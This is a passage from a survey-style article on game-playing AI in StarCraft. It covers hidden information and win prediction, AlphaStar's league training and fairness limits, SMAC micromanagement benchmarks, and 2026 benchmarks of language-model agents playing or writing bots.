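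With a 32-billion-parameter model making the decisions, the win rate against the three strongest built-in opponents that don't cheat rose from 20% to 50%, from 25% to 40% and from 20% to 50%. Each figure rests on only 20 matches, but the combined rise from 13 to 28 wins in 60 is unlikely to be chance. The forecasts do not account for all of the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model won none of its 20 matches against the strongest of these opponents. It won one when it could reconsider each action, two with an untrained language model as forecaster, and four with the trained world model. These numbers are too small to separate the contributions reliably. Reconsidering alone cut the share of the match in which the program could not produce units for lack of supply from 59% to 9%, and the trained world model cut it further to 6%. Each decision then took nearly 12 seconds instead of 2, and the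 researchers paused the game while the program computed.

### How much the hidden part is worth

One way to measure the value of hidden information is to predict the winner with and without it. Ferenczi, Newbury and colleagues (2024), in *Carefully Structured Compression*, trained neural networks to do this from the overview map and figures such as resources collected. At the 15-minute mark, their network picked the winner in 75.9% of ladder matches with one player's view and 82.0% with both. For tournament matches, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 80.6%. Adding the second view removed about a quarter of the errors on the ladder and more than a third in tournaments. Tournament opponents may be closer in skill, which would make one side's economy a weaker clue to who is ahead, but the experiment did not test this.

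Ferenczi and colleagues list earlier results, all from one player's view. A network from the 2017 StarCraft II release reached 65% accuracy on ladder matches. Białecki and colleagues reached 67.4% to 69.5% on tournament matches with three simpler methods, which were about as accurate as the new network when it was given one player's view. Kulinski and colleagues reached 59.4% from map images alone. That figure is an average over the whole match, not a measurement at 15 minutes. Ferenczi and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different inputs, matches and models.

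They also warn about measuring accuracy at a fixed time point. The winner becomes much easier to predict as a match nears its end, so accuracy at 15 minutes depends heavily on how many matches end around then. They therefore also plotted accuracy against the percentage of the match that had passed. The problem matters less when comparing one view with two, because the time point is the same for both.

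AlphaStar improved from 22% to 82% when its value function received both sides' information during training. Suppose the opponent has secretly built an army that will win the match. A value function limited to one side's information still predicts an even match, so training penalizes whatever the program does next for the coming defeat. With information about the army, the value function already predicts the defeat, so training doesn't penalize those later actions for it.

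Extra information helps a bot only if the bot can use it. The defogger's developers connected it to a strong rule-based Brood War bot and played 1,820 matches per setting. The bot won 61% with normal vision and 72% when it could see everything. When it used the defogger's predictions for five seconds ahead only to decide what to build, it won 66%, the same as when it used full vision only for that purpose. Using the predictions to steer the army never helped. When the estimate of the enemy's strength fluctuated, the army advanced, turned back and lost units needlessly. Even full vision lowered the win rate to 57% when the bot used it only to steer the army, probably because the bot's developers had tuned its rules for normal vision.

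Weber and colleagues were similarly surprised when their bot won 67% of its matches with full knowledge of the game state, but 78% with the tuned particle model. The bot won no more often with full knowledge than when it forgot every enemy that left its sight. They think full knowledge hurt the bot because it stopped scouting, and its scouts had also distracted the opponent and drawn off early attacks. Each version played only 36 matches, so the difference between 78% and 67% is four wins.

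### Strategies that beat one another in a circle

Even a player who knows everything about the present can't be sure what the opponent will do next. Many RTS strategies also have no fixed order of strength. An early attack tends to beat a fast expansion to a second base, which tends to beat heavy spending on defence because the defender falls behind economically. Heavy defence, in turn, tends to beat the early attack. The table gives invented but plausible win rates for the strategy in each row.

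| | Against early attack | Against fast expansion | Against heavy defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attack | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Fast expansion | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Heavy defence | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Such a relation, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, is called non-transitive. All three strategies win 50% on average, so a single rating for each would rate them equally and wrongly predict an even match for every pair. A player who chooses each strategy a third of the time wins 50% against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. This mix is safe, but it doesn't exploit an opponent's habits. Against an opponent who attacks early in 60% of matches and picks each of the others in 20%, always defending wins 58%. But the opponent may notice and switch to fast expansion, which wins 70% against a player who always defends.

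Real programs show the same pattern. Tavares (2017), in *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games*, treated whole StarCraft bots as strategies, estimated their win rates from matches between them, and found cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Departing from the equilibrium helped against opponents who chose poorly, but playing safe was necessary against strong ones. Tavares's group also built MegaBot, which picks one of three existing bots before each match and learns from the results. It outperformed each of the three and finished in the top half of two competitions, but it could not beat the strongest entrants because none of the three could. Erickson (2014) used replays of human matches instead, grouping similar build orders and tabulating the results of matches between the groups.

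Cycles are a problem for self-play, in which a program trains against its own latest version. Suppose the program starts with early attacks. It learns to beat them with heavy defence, then to beat heavy defence with fast expansion, and then to beat fast expansion with early attacks. If each version beats the previous one 70% of the time, the program appears to improve steadily, even though the fourth version is the same as the first. A real program changes gradually and picks up useful skills along the way, but it can still forget how to beat strategies it beat earlier.

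Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against all past versions equally. A program that has learned to expand still plays against versions that attack early, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of all versions approaches an equilibrium. However, the method wastes many matches on old versions that the program already beats almost every time.

### AlphaStar's league

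Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose past opponents more often if the program had trouble beating them. If the program beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the matches on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, three past versions that the program beats 95%, 60% and 30% of the time get weights of 0.0025, 0.16 and 0.49, or about 0.4%, 25% and 75% of the matches.

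Training against a pool of opponents only helps if at least one of them can exploit the program's weaknesses. AlphaStar's designers trained a league of twelve programs. Three of them, one per race, were main agents, meant to become strong all-round players. They played 35% of their matches against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league, with harder opponents chosen more often. The remaining 15% were against opponents they could no longer beat and past exploiters.

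The other nine were exploiters, three of which, the main exploiters, trained only to defeat the main agents. An exploiter does not have to be good in general. If a main agent relies on fast expansion, an exploiter that can play only one early attack can expose that weakness. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of matches, or ran out of time, the league stored a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the policy learned from human replays, so that it could look for a different weakness. The main agents then had to learn to beat the stored copy without losing their other skills. The six league exploiters searched in the same way for strategies that no player in the league could counter. Over 44 days the league accumulated almost 900 frozen players.

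Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in their smaller Protoss-only setup. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and an even mix of self-play and games against difficulty-weighted past opponents reached 1,540. To measure forgetting, they recorded each method's win rate against whichever past version did best against it, averaged over training. Plain self-play scored 46% and the mix 71%. Training only against past versions, weighted equally, scored 69% but reached a rating of just 1,143. Adding main exploiters to the mix raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

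The full league contained about 3 million cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one was an exploiter. Only about 200 such cycles consisted entirely of main agents, whose newer versions consistently beat the older ones.

A later StarCraft II project, *TStarBot-X* (2020), trained a league of 583 players. By the last day, its main agent beat all past versions and exploiters more than half the time, except for a few recent exploiters. It also changed its army to suit the opponent, producing large numbers of Hydralisks to shoot down flying Mutalisks and more Overseers to detect Lurkers, which attack from underground.

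AlphaStar's league training prepared it for a wide range of opponents, but not necessarily for one who had studied how it plays. It reached the top human league playing under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to learn its patterns of play. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches do not directly measure how easily people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

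## Planning at several scales in real time

Information about the opponent is useful only if a player can act on it in time, and players act at three levels. Strategy means deciding which economy and army to build, and it plays out over minutes. Tactics means deciding where and when the army fights, over tens of seconds. Micromanagement happens within fractions of a second. A player of the full game has to handle all three at once, using the same supply of minerals and a single stream of commands.

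### One decision at three levels

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a match in which a Zerg player told a language model they wanted an army of flying units. The model suggested Mutalisks, fast flyers that can attack anything, and Corruptors, which shoot down other aircraft. Hand-written rules then turned the plan into commands.

In StarCraft II such a switch starts with a Lair, an upgrade of the main building that costs 150 minerals and 100 gas and takes 57 seconds. The Lair allows a Spire (200 minerals, 200 gas, 71 seconds), and the Spire allows Mutalisks (100 minerals, 100 gas, 24 seconds each). Including the Lair and Spire, ten Mutalisks cost 1,350 minerals and 1,300 gas, and the first ones appear at least two and a half minutes after the decision. The same resources would have bought 18 Roaches, so until then the ground army is weaker than it could have been.

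Once the Mutalisks have hatched, the player has to pick a target, perhaps the workers at a lightly defended base, and leave before the enemy army arrives. During the raid, the player has to pull damaged Mutalisks back within a second or so.

A mistake at one level can waste good work at the others. Ten Mutalisks that fly over a row of anti-aircraft turrets die within seconds, however well the player ran the economy. Skilful steering can't save the switch to Mutalisks if the opponent scouted the Spire and already has turrets everywhere. The levels also compete for the player's attention. A player who gives 300 commands a minute and uses all of them on the Mutalisks during a 20-second raid has 100 fewer for the base, where minerals pile up unspent.

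*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) records a program, playing Protoss, that started switching to aircraft but did not complete the switch. After five minutes it ordered a weapons upgrade for aircraft, then a Stargate, the building that produces aircraft, and later an armour upgrade for them, but it never ordered a combat aircraft. The program had enough resources for each purchase when it made it, but it did not coordinate the purchases.

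### Studying one level at a time

Because the levels interfere with one another, researchers often study one separately. Build-order planning is the search for the fastest way to produce a given set of units. The economy follows fixed rules, so a program can simulate it without running the game and search through possible sequences. Suppose a worker costs 50 minerals, takes 12 seconds to produce and gathers about one mineral per second. It will have gathered as much as it cost about a minute after the player orders it. A search for the quickest single soldier will therefore skip extra workers, while a search for twenty soldiers will build workers first. The calculation leaves out the opponent, so the fastest route to twenty soldiers may leave the base undefended when an attack comes. Instead of computing build choices, a program can learn them from replays.

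Combat search starts from two armies already on the battlefield and looks for good orders. Many programs limit the number of choices by choosing among scripts, short hand-written rules such as "attack the nearest enemy". *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such methods, including Portfolio Greedy Search, which improves an assignment of scripts to units step by step. With two scripts and 20 units there are 2^20 assignments, about a million. A greedy search can go through the units one at a time, simulate the battle with each script for that unit, and keep the better one, so one pass takes 40 simulations. It can miss an improvement that requires two units to change scripts together, but Portfolio Greedy Search beat two standard game-tree searches in some situations.

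### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The best-known test of micromanagement alone, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC) by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), gives every unit its own decision-maker. It has 14 StarCraft II battles against an army controlled by the game's built-in opponent. Some have equal sides, such as three Stalkers and five Zealots (both Protoss soldiers) on each side. In others the learning side is outnumbered, for instance with 27 Marines against 30, or six Zealots against 24 Zerglings in a narrow corridor.

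Each unit can see only within a distance of nine and shoot only within a distance of six. It observes the distance, direction, type and health of nearby units, and can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can move, attack a particular enemy in range, or stop, which gives between 7 and 70 options depending on the battle. The algorithm may use the full game state during training, but in the test each unit has to act on its own observations. By default, the algorithm receives rewards for damage, kills and victory. A battle that reaches the time limit counts as a defeat.

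One skill needed in these battles is focus fire, in which units attack one enemy together. A Marine has 45 health and does 6 damage per shot, so it takes eight shots to kill one. If five Marines fight five others, all firing at the same moments and each shooting at its opposite number, all ten die at the eighth volley. If one team instead concentrates its fire on one enemy at a time, it kills an enemy every two volleys. After eight volleys it has killed four and lost two, so three Marines face one. It has also wasted two of the ten shots it fired for each kill, which players call overkill. Larger armies lose a lot of damage this way. Another skill is kiting, in which units with a longer range shoot, step back while the enemy chases them, and shoot again.

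By 2022 algorithms won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) showed that on some maps this required hardly any observation. They trained policies that received only the unit's number and the time step. With one of the two algorithms they used, these blind policies did as well as normal ones on four maps and won often on several others. At least one of the algorithms learned a good blind policy on ten of the 14 maps.

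Every battle on a map began with the same units in the same places, against an opponent following the same script. A sequence of orders that worked once would work almost every time, so a policy could memorize it. The units' limited sight also mattered little, because they stood close together and mostly saw the same enemies.

In SMACv2, a program draws each team at random from three unit types and varies the starting positions, so that the two sides either mirror each other or one surrounds the other. Units have their real sight and attack ranges from the game, except that close-combat units are given a minimum range. Blind policies failed on every map. Normal algorithms often won on some maps where the teams were equal in size, but very rarely won with 20 units against 23.

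Ellis and colleagues added a harder variant in which units need information from one another. The first unit to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, but in the recommended setting its teammates never can, even from close by. With six units against five, algorithms came close to solving some maps when everyone could see every enemy in range, but struggled when only the first unit to spot an enemy could see it. According to *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), later work confirmed that SMACv2 is hard. Researchers still use both versions, as in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

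Samvelyan and colleagues did not intend SMAC for training programs to play the full game, and a policy that does well in SMAC would lack much of what the full game requires. Retreating to wait for reinforcements is pointless in SMAC because none arrive. A victory with one wounded survivor counts as much as one without losses, whereas in a match the survivors fight again. SMAC also doesn't require a player to divide limited attention. In its usual setting each unit chooses an action every eight game steps, so 27 Marines can receive about 4,500 orders a minute, many times what a professional manages, and there is no base to run.

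### Evolving strategy on top of scripts

A simple way to join the levels is to keep the lower ones fixed while a program learns the upper one. *NeuroPAL* (O'Connor, Lee and Parker, 2025) does this in Brood War with neural networks that take part of the map and some economic figures as input, and choose what to produce, where to send a scout, or whether to attack or defend. Code adapted from Steamhammer, an existing bot, carries out these choices. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT trains the networks by changing their structure as well as the strength of their connections.

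Judging the networks takes most of the work, because results vary so much from match to match. If a network wins half its matches, its measured win rate over ten matches has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and over fifty matches still 7. NeuroPAL gives each network ten matches in most generations and fifty in every sixteenth. It then adjusts the quick scores with the last thorough one:

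adjusted score = quick score × (own thorough score / best thorough score).

One cycle of 16 generations thus takes 200 matches for each place in the population, instead of 800 with thorough tests throughout.

O'Connor and colleagues report that networks played effectively within 20,000 evaluations, compared with at least 40,000 for NEAT alone. Their graph supports a smaller saving, since its caption gives 20% fewer evaluations for similar performance. The graph also compares ten NeuroPAL runs with only one NEAT run. Some networks discovered the "proxy barracks", a Barracks built secretly near the enemy base so that the first soldiers arrive early. All the games were played on one map, with Terran against a built-in Terran opponent. The researchers measured success with a score for production, destruction and victory and gave no win rates, so it is hard to say how well the networks played.

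Because the scripts are fixed, evolution also adapts the strategy to their weaknesses, for example by avoiding aircraft that they would waste in battle.

### Learning groups and their tactics together

Bai and colleagues' program makes decisions at two levels within a battle. At the upper level, it decides how many groups to divide its Marines into, and a standard clustering method then forms the groups from Marines that stand close together. At the lower level, each group picks one of eleven scripts, such as retreating, luring the enemy, or concentrating on the weakest nearby target.

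The upper level uses an influence map, a grid that shows which side controls each area. Every friendly Marine adds 16 to its own square and 9, 4 and 1 to the rings of squares around it, while enemies subtract the same amounts. The program turns the grid into a coloured image, counts how often each colour occurs, and condenses the counts into a 24-bit code. Two battles with the same arrangement in different corners of the map get the same code, so the program can apply experience from one to the other.

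The program stores its experience in tables, with one value Q(s, a) for each situation s and choice a. After every choice it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward and the maximum runs over the choices available in the next situation, s′. If the entry is 10, the reward 5 and the best next value 20, the entry rises to 11.3. The upper table learns from the difference in health between the two sides. Each group has its own reward for the damage and kills it achieves and suffers, which makes it easier to tell which group fought well.

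The program fought test battles with four or eight Marines a side in six starting formations. It won between 92.5% and 100% of them, while MAPPO, a widely used neural-network method, won them all. On a separate battle score, it did better than MAPPO in two formations and worse in four. Removing either the influence map or the grouping generally made it worse. Its main advantage is that people can read its tables and see, for example, which scripts suit which formation and that doing nothing has the lowest value. However, the formations are fixed and the opponent is the built-in one, so these battles have the weakness that Ellis and colleagues found in SMAC. The hierarchy also covers only combat, with no level for managing the economy.

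### What thinking costs while the game runs

Language models bring knowledge of strategy that the methods above have to learn or receive from a programmer, but they are slow. In the world-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a single decision took more than twice as long as the Marine battle described earlier, which lasts about five seconds. The game waited for each decision, so the experiment's win rates don't include the effect of the delay.

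*The World Won't Wait* (2026) warns that scores from paused games may not predict how well a model plays when the game keeps running. *OmniGameArena* (2026) measures the difference in other games by adding the model's response time to the game clock before carrying out its action. In one set of matches, this cut actions per player from about 42 to 18, and more matches ended in low-scoring draws.

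A model can answer faster if it reasons less. In *LOLPlay* (2026), which tests models in the online battle game League of Legends, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 16.7 seconds per response at high reasoning effort and 7.5 at low effort. At low effort it gave 44 responses per task instead of 27, and completed 25% of the tasks instead of 16.7%. Speed alone doesn't help, though. A DeepSeek model in the same benchmark usually used up its 100 permitted responses before the time ran out, because many of its actions achieved nothing. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) instead avoids the delay by having models write a bot before the match.

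### Brood War Bench

In September 2026, Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* had language models play Brood War against one another without pauses. The models ran inside coding agents, programs that let a model execute commands on a computer, and sent their orders in batches. The total of 171 matches is consistent with a single round robin among 19 combinations of model and reasoning effort, and the leading entries each played 18 matches, as that format would require.

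| Model and reasoning effort | Wins–losses | APM | Cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |

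Every entry in the table averaged fewer than 30 actions per minute, the low end of the human range, and the slowest gave one command every seven and a half seconds. Older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were still reasoning. Newer models did this less often. Swerdlow suspects that this habit explains why some models did better at lower effort. The table supports this only in part, since Astra won most at its highest setting and Sol at its medium one. With 18 matches each, a difference of one or two wins means little.

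In one of the slowest matches, xAI's Grok 4.6 sent six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit. Other models sent a single worker to harass the enemy base, which worked surprisingly well because the opponent often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond.

Many failures came from poor connections between the levels. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often created separate subagents to run the economy, produce soldiers and command them. The subagents hardly communicated, so the commander sent each new soldier straight into an attack while the others were preparing a larger army. In matches where Swerdlow gave Codex some direction, it coordinated its subagents and timed its attacks much better. Claude Fable tried hardest to develop its technology, and in one match it completed the switch to Mutalisks and won. In another, it built advanced production buildings but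 too small an army, and Claude Opus 5 overran it.

Swerdlow concluded that no model played above beginner level, and that a beginner who used the well-known early attack of building defensive cannons inside the enemy base would have won every match. Swerdlow judged this from watching the matches. The models played only each other, so their win rates can't confirm it, but their action rates and the way they sent out soldiers one at a time make it believable.

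### A slow planner and a fast controller

Even with the game paused, a language model can lose track of its plan. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) call this "strategic drift", in which the model reacts to what it has just observed and its decisions no longer form a coherent strategy. Their program, EpicStar, stores 4,592 situations and actions from five matches won by a rule-based bot. During a match, it looks up the stored situations most similar to the current one at the same point in the game. It can then repeat the stored action or have the model propose new ones.

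With GPT-4 Turbo, EpicStar won 75% of its matches at the fifth of the game's ten difficulty levels, compared with 60% for an earlier method that summarises recent observations. At the sixth level, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it won 15%, compared with 8% for the earlier method. Wu and Hu took the earlier method's figures from its own publication and didn't rerun it on their maps. Part of the gain may also come from copying a competent bot.

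JEV-Star uses different models to plan and to choose the next action. JEV, a commercial model that selects from a list of options, chooses a command up to once a second. GPT-6 Astra writes a plan about once a minute and after important events. The game keeps running while the models respond, so JEV uses the old plan until a new one arrives. JEV's median response time was 0.42 seconds. The planner's was 27.6 seconds, which is tolerable for a plan meant to last minutes.

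The program that bought a Stargate and no aircraft was JEV without the planner. It also spent the whole 20-minute match on one base. A second base costs 400 minerals, and the program's list of options included only what it could afford. It kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 minerals when it chose, so a second base never appeared on the list. It also called off five of its six attacks within two seconds.

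The planner can correct both faults because its plan changes the list. When the plan reserves minerals for a base, the software hides less important purchases until there are enough minerals for the base. The plan also sets separate conditions for starting and ending an attack, and a minimum time before the army may change course. In one match, the planner requested a second base after 1 minute 34 seconds. At 2:56 the program had 400 minerals, and JEV chose the base in 0.39 seconds. At 7:32 a new plan called for an attack, and the software sent 24 attack orders within a second.

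With the planner, the program played Protoss against the built-in Zerg opponent. It won one match each at levels five and six and two at level seven, the strongest level at which the opponent doesn't cheat. It lost its only match at level eight, where the opponent has an unfair view of the map. In the four wins JEV made about 54 choices a minute, but two thirds were to wait. The remaining 17 or so commands a minute are close to the rates in Brood War Bench, though a single command could send the whole army. A match cost $3.71 on average, including $3.56 for the planner.

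Ma and colleagues point out that four wins are too few to estimate a win rate reliably. A program that wins half its matches would win four in a row one time in sixteen. Ma and colleagues also improved the list of options and the handling of commands when they added the planner. They tested JEV alone in only one full match, against level two. The records show how saving for a base and sticking to an attack worked, but not how much of the improvement came from planning.

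Planning helped much less in small battles. On 35 maps from a later variant of SMAC, with three battles on each, the program destroyed 38% of enemy units on average with a plan and 17% without one, but it won only 7 of 105 battles with a plan and 3 without. Here the game waited for each decision, so slow responses can't explain the defeats. JEV chose separately for each unit, and several healers often picked the same patient, although the game allows only one to treat it. Units also stood still too much. In 930 cases where a unit had just fired, an enemy fighter was close by and there was room to step away, the unit kept attacking 794 times and moved to a safer distance 63 times.

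## How programs are measured against people and other programs

JEV-Star played only against the opponent built into StarCraft II, and Brood War Bench ranks language models only against one another, so neither result shows how these programs would do against a good human player. Because a StarCraft match has a clear winner, researchers can compare programs without judging how well each one played, but how much a win means depends on the opponent.

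### Opponents and ratings

A rating system puts results against different opponents on one scale. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated R beats an opponent rated R′ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points and 91% with a lead of 400. On the scale that Vinyals and colleagues used for their smaller Protoss-only experiments, the built-in Elite opponent, the strongest that doesn't cheat, scores 603, and a policy trained only to imitate human players scores 936. The formula predicts that the imitation policy beats Elite in 87% of matches, and a separate test of such a policy against Elite also gave 87%. The predictions can be much less accurate when strategies beat one another in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

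The ten built-in difficulty levels are free, always available and identical for everyone, but they cover only part of the range of human skill. After extra training on matches won by strong players, AlphaStar's Protoss imitation policy beat the Elite level 96% of the time. On the ladder, the imitation policies for the three races averaged a rating of 3,699, better than 84% of players, while the finished AlphaStar averaged about 6,050. A program that nearly always beats Elite could therefore have a rating anywhere between those two.

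Programs have now also reached the top level of the game's built-in opponents. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, the raw interface and an empty file, and had them write a program that plays without further help from the model. They tested each program in 16 matches at each level, on maps it had not seen. At the Elite level, programs by Claude Opus 4.8 won no matches, those by the later Claude Fable 5 won 59% on average, and three by GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16. Against the strongest cheating level, every program by Fable lost all its matches, while Astra's three won 16, 5 and 12. If a program wins all 16 at that level, matches against the built-in opponents can't show whether another program is stronger.

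The best bots written by people are harder to beat. In the AIIDE competition, every bot plays every other bot repeatedly on each of ten maps, and the bots are ranked by overall win rate. Bots may save files between matches, so they can learn about their opponents. The bot Steamhammer tried 65 openings in 200 recorded matches against BananaBrain, the winner of the 2022 competition, and won 12% of them. Against another bot, it found a good opening only near the end and won its last eight matches with it. The tournament therefore also measures how well a bot performs against opponents that have learned from earlier matches with it. The competition continues, and Steamhammer's web page lists a version for AIIDE 2026.

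The StarCraft II ladder offers a wider range of opponents than any tournament. It sorts players by rating into seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster, and matches people of similar strength. These players also have habits and favourite strategies that nobody designed for a test.

### Conditions for a fair match

Before AlphaStar, the most successful StarCraft II bots issued tens of thousands of actions per minute or watched the whole map at once. Such a bot can win battles that no person could win with the same army, so its results are weak evidence about its strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for matches between programs and people. They worked out AlphaStar's restrictions with professional players and Blizzard employees.

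AlphaStar had to look at the map through a camera, as a person does. It lacked some information about enemy units outside the camera view and could place buildings only inside the view. Moving the camera used an action. In a test of the imitation policy against Elite, the camera lowered the win rate from 96% to 87%. AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can with the groups they save on their keyboards. Its aim was more precise than a person's outside the camera view and less precise inside it, because it always chose targets from the same 256 × 256 grid.

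AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation. It set the time of its next observation in advance, on average 370 milliseconds later and occasionally several seconds later. If an attack began halfway through an average gap, AlphaStar would respond after about 300 milliseconds, with 185 milliseconds until the next observation and 110 to act on it.

Limits on actions per minute (APM) are harder to set, because a program's actions are difficult to compare with a person's. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. But one of its actions could combine a selection, a command and a target, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the game counts this as up to three actions. The limit could therefore reach 792 APM by the game's count. People also issue many redundant commands, such as clicking several times on the same spot. StarCraft II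 separately reports effective actions, which exclude these. By that count, AlphaStar averaged 211 a minute with Zerg and human players averaged 205. In their fastest moments, at the 99.9th percentile, people reached 1,259 and AlphaStar reached 655. But a program can carry out each action with a precision that people can't sustain.

To find out how much AlphaStar's strength depended on speed, the researchers trained versions with different limits in their Protoss-only setup.

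| Actions allowed, compared with AlphaStar | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the number of actions AlphaStar was allowed made almost no difference, and removing the limit made it weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions may have focused on micromanagement during training at the expense of learning varied strategies. The training runs were short, so a fast version might have overtaken the others with more time. Still, the experiment is good evidence that AlphaStar's strength did not come from a generous limit.

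Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO, felt that AlphaStar was very fair to play against and that its control was precise but within human reach. Wünsch had helped DeepMind set the restrictions and was a co-author of the paper, so his opinion is not independent. Grzegorz Komincz, another professional, thought the restrictions made for compelling games and could still see some of the program's weaknesses.

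The restrictions also matter when interpreting older results. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reported that professionals won only one of eleven matches against AlphaStar in January 2019. DeepMind tightened the limits on AlphaStar's actions before evaluating a later version on the ladder that year.

### AlphaStar on the ladder

AlphaStar played on the ladder under anonymous accounts. The matchmaking system chose the maps and opponents, and AlphaStar received no information about who it was playing. The researchers tested three stages of training with each race. The imitation policy played 30 matches, and a version trained in the league for 27 days played 60. The final version, trained there for 44 days, started from the 27-day version's rating and played 30 more.

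| Race | Final rating (MMR) | Wins in 30 matches | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the top league, and Vinyals and colleagues summarised them as above 99.8% of ranked players. Thirty matches leave considerable uncertainty, since 18 wins are compatible with a true win rate between about 42% and 75%. Results for single matchups are even less certain. As Protoss, AlphaStar played only four Terran players and beat them all, and the researchers gave no rating for that matchup. The overall placing is more certain, because the 27-day version had already reached the top 0.5% over its 60 matches per race.

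AlphaStar was a very strong player, but with Terran and Zerg it lost 12 of its 30 matches. Vinyals and colleagues had it play anonymously to measure its strength under roughly constant conditions, rather than its resistance to opponents who had studied it. Professionals normally study an opponent's replays before an important match, and bots at AIIDE learn from hundreds of matches against each other. AlphaStar's record against prepared opponents might have been worse.

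Each of the twelve programs in AlphaStar's league trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, for a total of 384 chips and about 17,000 chip-days. The network is small by current standards. It has 139 million parameters and needs 55 million of them to play, less than 1% of the 8 billion in the language model that Zhang and colleagues used as a world model.

### What was left to test after 2019

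AlphaStar reached StarCraft's top league in 2019, showing that a neural network can learn to play the full game as well as very strong people under roughly human restrictions. One can therefore argue that StarCraft is finished as a test. However, AlphaStar did not show whether a program can reach that level without human matches to learn from, and it needed a great deal of computing power.

AlphaStar could only play StarCraft II. Its twelve programs trained exclusively on that game, and it needed a separate network for each race. AI companies build language models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude for many kinds of work, so a StarCraft match can show how well they handle a demanding task that their training did not target. StarCraft is still a hard test for them, since the models in Brood War Bench played like beginners. Slow responses explain part of their weakness, and a benchmark can remove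 this factor by asking the models to write a bot beforehand.

### Bots written in an hour

StarSkirmish Bench gives a language model one hour to write a Protoss bot for Brood War in C++. The model starts with a bot that only gathers minerals, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, a combat simulator and a map analyser. During the hour it can play practice matches and read reports on them. Only the bot in the folder when the time runs out counts.

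The latest version, 0.2, came out on 15 October 2026 and covers nine models. Each model writes five bots in separate runs. Each bot plays 18 matches against each of 13 fixed opponents (ten human-written competition bots and the three demonstration bots), so a model's score is based on 1,170 matches. GPT-6 Astra had the highest win rate, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost just over a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, practically tied at 37% to 39%.

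Astra's bots won only 7% of their matches, or about 19 of 270, against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. No other model did better. The human developers have had years to improve their bots, so having only an hour is a severe handicap for a model. However, McPheeters points out that real bot tournaments are much harder than this test, which uses only three two-player maps. A StarSkirmish bot also plays only one of the three races and faces only opponents of that race.

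Astra wrote StarCraft II programs that could beat the strongest built-in opponent, but its Brood War bots almost always lost to the best bots written by people. The two tests involved different games, programming languages and working times, but the difference in the opponents' strength probably explains much of the gap.

The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice matches it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Argon played them early in the hour, while their bots were still losing. Fable was an exception: it practised almost entirely against weaker bots and still scored 37%. The pattern doesn't prove that harder practice raises the score, because a better programmer may be ready for strong opponents sooner. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Argon's best and worst bots were 18 percentage points apart and Astra's were nine apart,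 so testing one bot per model would have given a much less reliable ranking.

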